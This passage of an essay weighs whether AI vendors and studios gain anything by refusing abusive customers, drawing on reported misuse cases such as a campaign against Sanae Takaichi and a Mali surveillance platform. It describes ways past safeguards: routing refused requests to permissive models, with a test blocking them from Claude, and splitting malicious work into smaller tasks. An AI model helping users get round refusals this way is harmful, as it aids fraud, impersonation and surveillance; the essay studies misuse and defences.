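The best-documented case of someone carrying on after a refusal involves political impersonation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included complaints to politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. OpenAI says the model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other reports mentioned locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models.

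The campaign achieved very little. OpenAI found that its YouTube videos had single-digit views and that none of its images on the art site Pixiv had more than 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. But the refusal doesn't explain this poor result, because the data-centre campaign had ChatGPT's help and also found hardly any audience.

OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was increasingly seeing offenders use several models. This isn't always a response to refusals. The dating-app studio gave each model a different job, and might well have done so even if none had refused anything. A service for biology researchers, described in Anthropic's September 2026 report, is better evidence that refusals send users to other models. Its developer sent requests that Claude would refuse to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if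 any such request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. A scam service could route its requests the same way.

Other customers stay with the same vendor and change their requests. An Iranian operator used free Claude accounts to build phishing pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks.

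Some people also choose a restricted model when they have alternatives. The operators of the data-centre campaign used virtual private networks to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't offer it, even though Chinese open models were available. OpenAI says it can't determine why. They may have wanted better English or been used to ChatGPT.

These cases can't show how often refused customers go elsewhere. Vendors mostly learn about the people who come back or whom another company reports. Someone who gives up after a refusal looks the same in a vendor's records as someone who switches to a model on their own computer. Studios know even less, since a client they turn down has no reason to tell them who took the job.

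### Is refusal futile?

One argument against refusing is that if the client will get the system anyway, the vendor loses a sale and protects nobody. This is most persuasive for simple tools. The pill seller's adverts, for example, need only modest writing ability, which a free model can supply. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had found no evidence that its models gave malware developers capabilities they couldn't get from public sources, which gives the argument some support.

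The published cases suggest that the delay from a refusal can be short, though delay is the usual defence of refusing customers who can go elsewhere. The campaign against Takaichi was under way within about two weeks of the refusal, and the biology service recovered from its ban within days. Neither case involved a studio. A client who loses a studio halfway through a ten-week project may have to start again, which would be a longer delay, but nobody has published figures on such delays.

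The evidence on cost is worse for vendors. A customer who moves from Anthropic to a transfer station may pay 90% less. Running the dating apps on an open model would also have been affordable. Willison found seven companies offering Kimi K3 in July 2026, mostly at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output. If each of the apps' 2.36 million messages required 1,500 tokens of input and 50 of output, the total would be about $12,400 for two weeks, or 50 cents for each person the personas talked to. Those companies do have rules of their own, however.

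A refused customer may also have to accept lower quality. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three unofficial services that claimed to sell access to leading models. The models they supplied often behaved differently from the official versions, and some services appeared to have substituted a different model. Customers of uncensored applications also seem to value better models. Lin and colleagues found that 37 of the 52 applications offered at least one closed model or one with safeguards. One, Muah.AI, reserved GPT-4 and other more powerful models for its more expensive memberships.

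Lower quality may not reduce the harm. In an operation linked to the Russian network Rybar, a single ChatGPT prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most viewed got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827, so the audience probably mattered far more than the writing. A romance scammer needs a convincing translation and people to target, and an open model can provide the translation.

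The claim that refusals produce evidence has better support. Anthropic's reports helped OpenAI connect an influence operation on Claude with an actor OpenAI had banned. OpenAI also learned about the wider Chinese operation because the user came back with status reports, which described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user could return only because OpenAI had refused the request without banning them. A vendor that closes every suspicious account immediately may lose the chance to learn what the customer is doing, while one that waits may let the harm continue. Waiting is much harder to justify for fraud, because each day can bring new victims.

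Vendors lose evidence of misuse when the work moves offline. An independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and disrupted the development work, but the ban did not affect the platform already in use. Refusing before a system exists is therefore more effective than banning its builder afterwards, at least when the customer still needs help to finish it.

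Studios can also make it harder for a scammer to find a willing builder, but only if many of them refuse. If half of all studios would accept the brief, the scammer has to approach two on average. If one in ten would, the scammer has to approach ten on average, and the nine that refuse will have heard the plan and may have kept the emails. A widely shared refusal policy could therefore make a large difference, although nobody has measured how many studios would accept.

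A studio is responsible for what it builds, even if another studio is certain to take the job if it refuses. A locksmith who knowingly opens a stranger's house for a burglar can't defend this by pointing out that there are other locksmiths. The law on knowingly helping a fraud also doesn't generally excuse a supplier just because the fraudster had alternatives. This argument doesn't require data on whether refused customers find another supplier, and it is the strongest reply for fraud and for impersonation meant to deceive.

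The case for refusing is weaker where the client is honest and the system could be made lawful. If a studio turns away a letting agent who wants applicants ranked by postcode, the agent may hire someone who builds the ranking without testing it, or may do it in a spreadsheet. The applicants are then worse off than if the studio had taken the job on condition that it could test the ranking and remove the postcodes.
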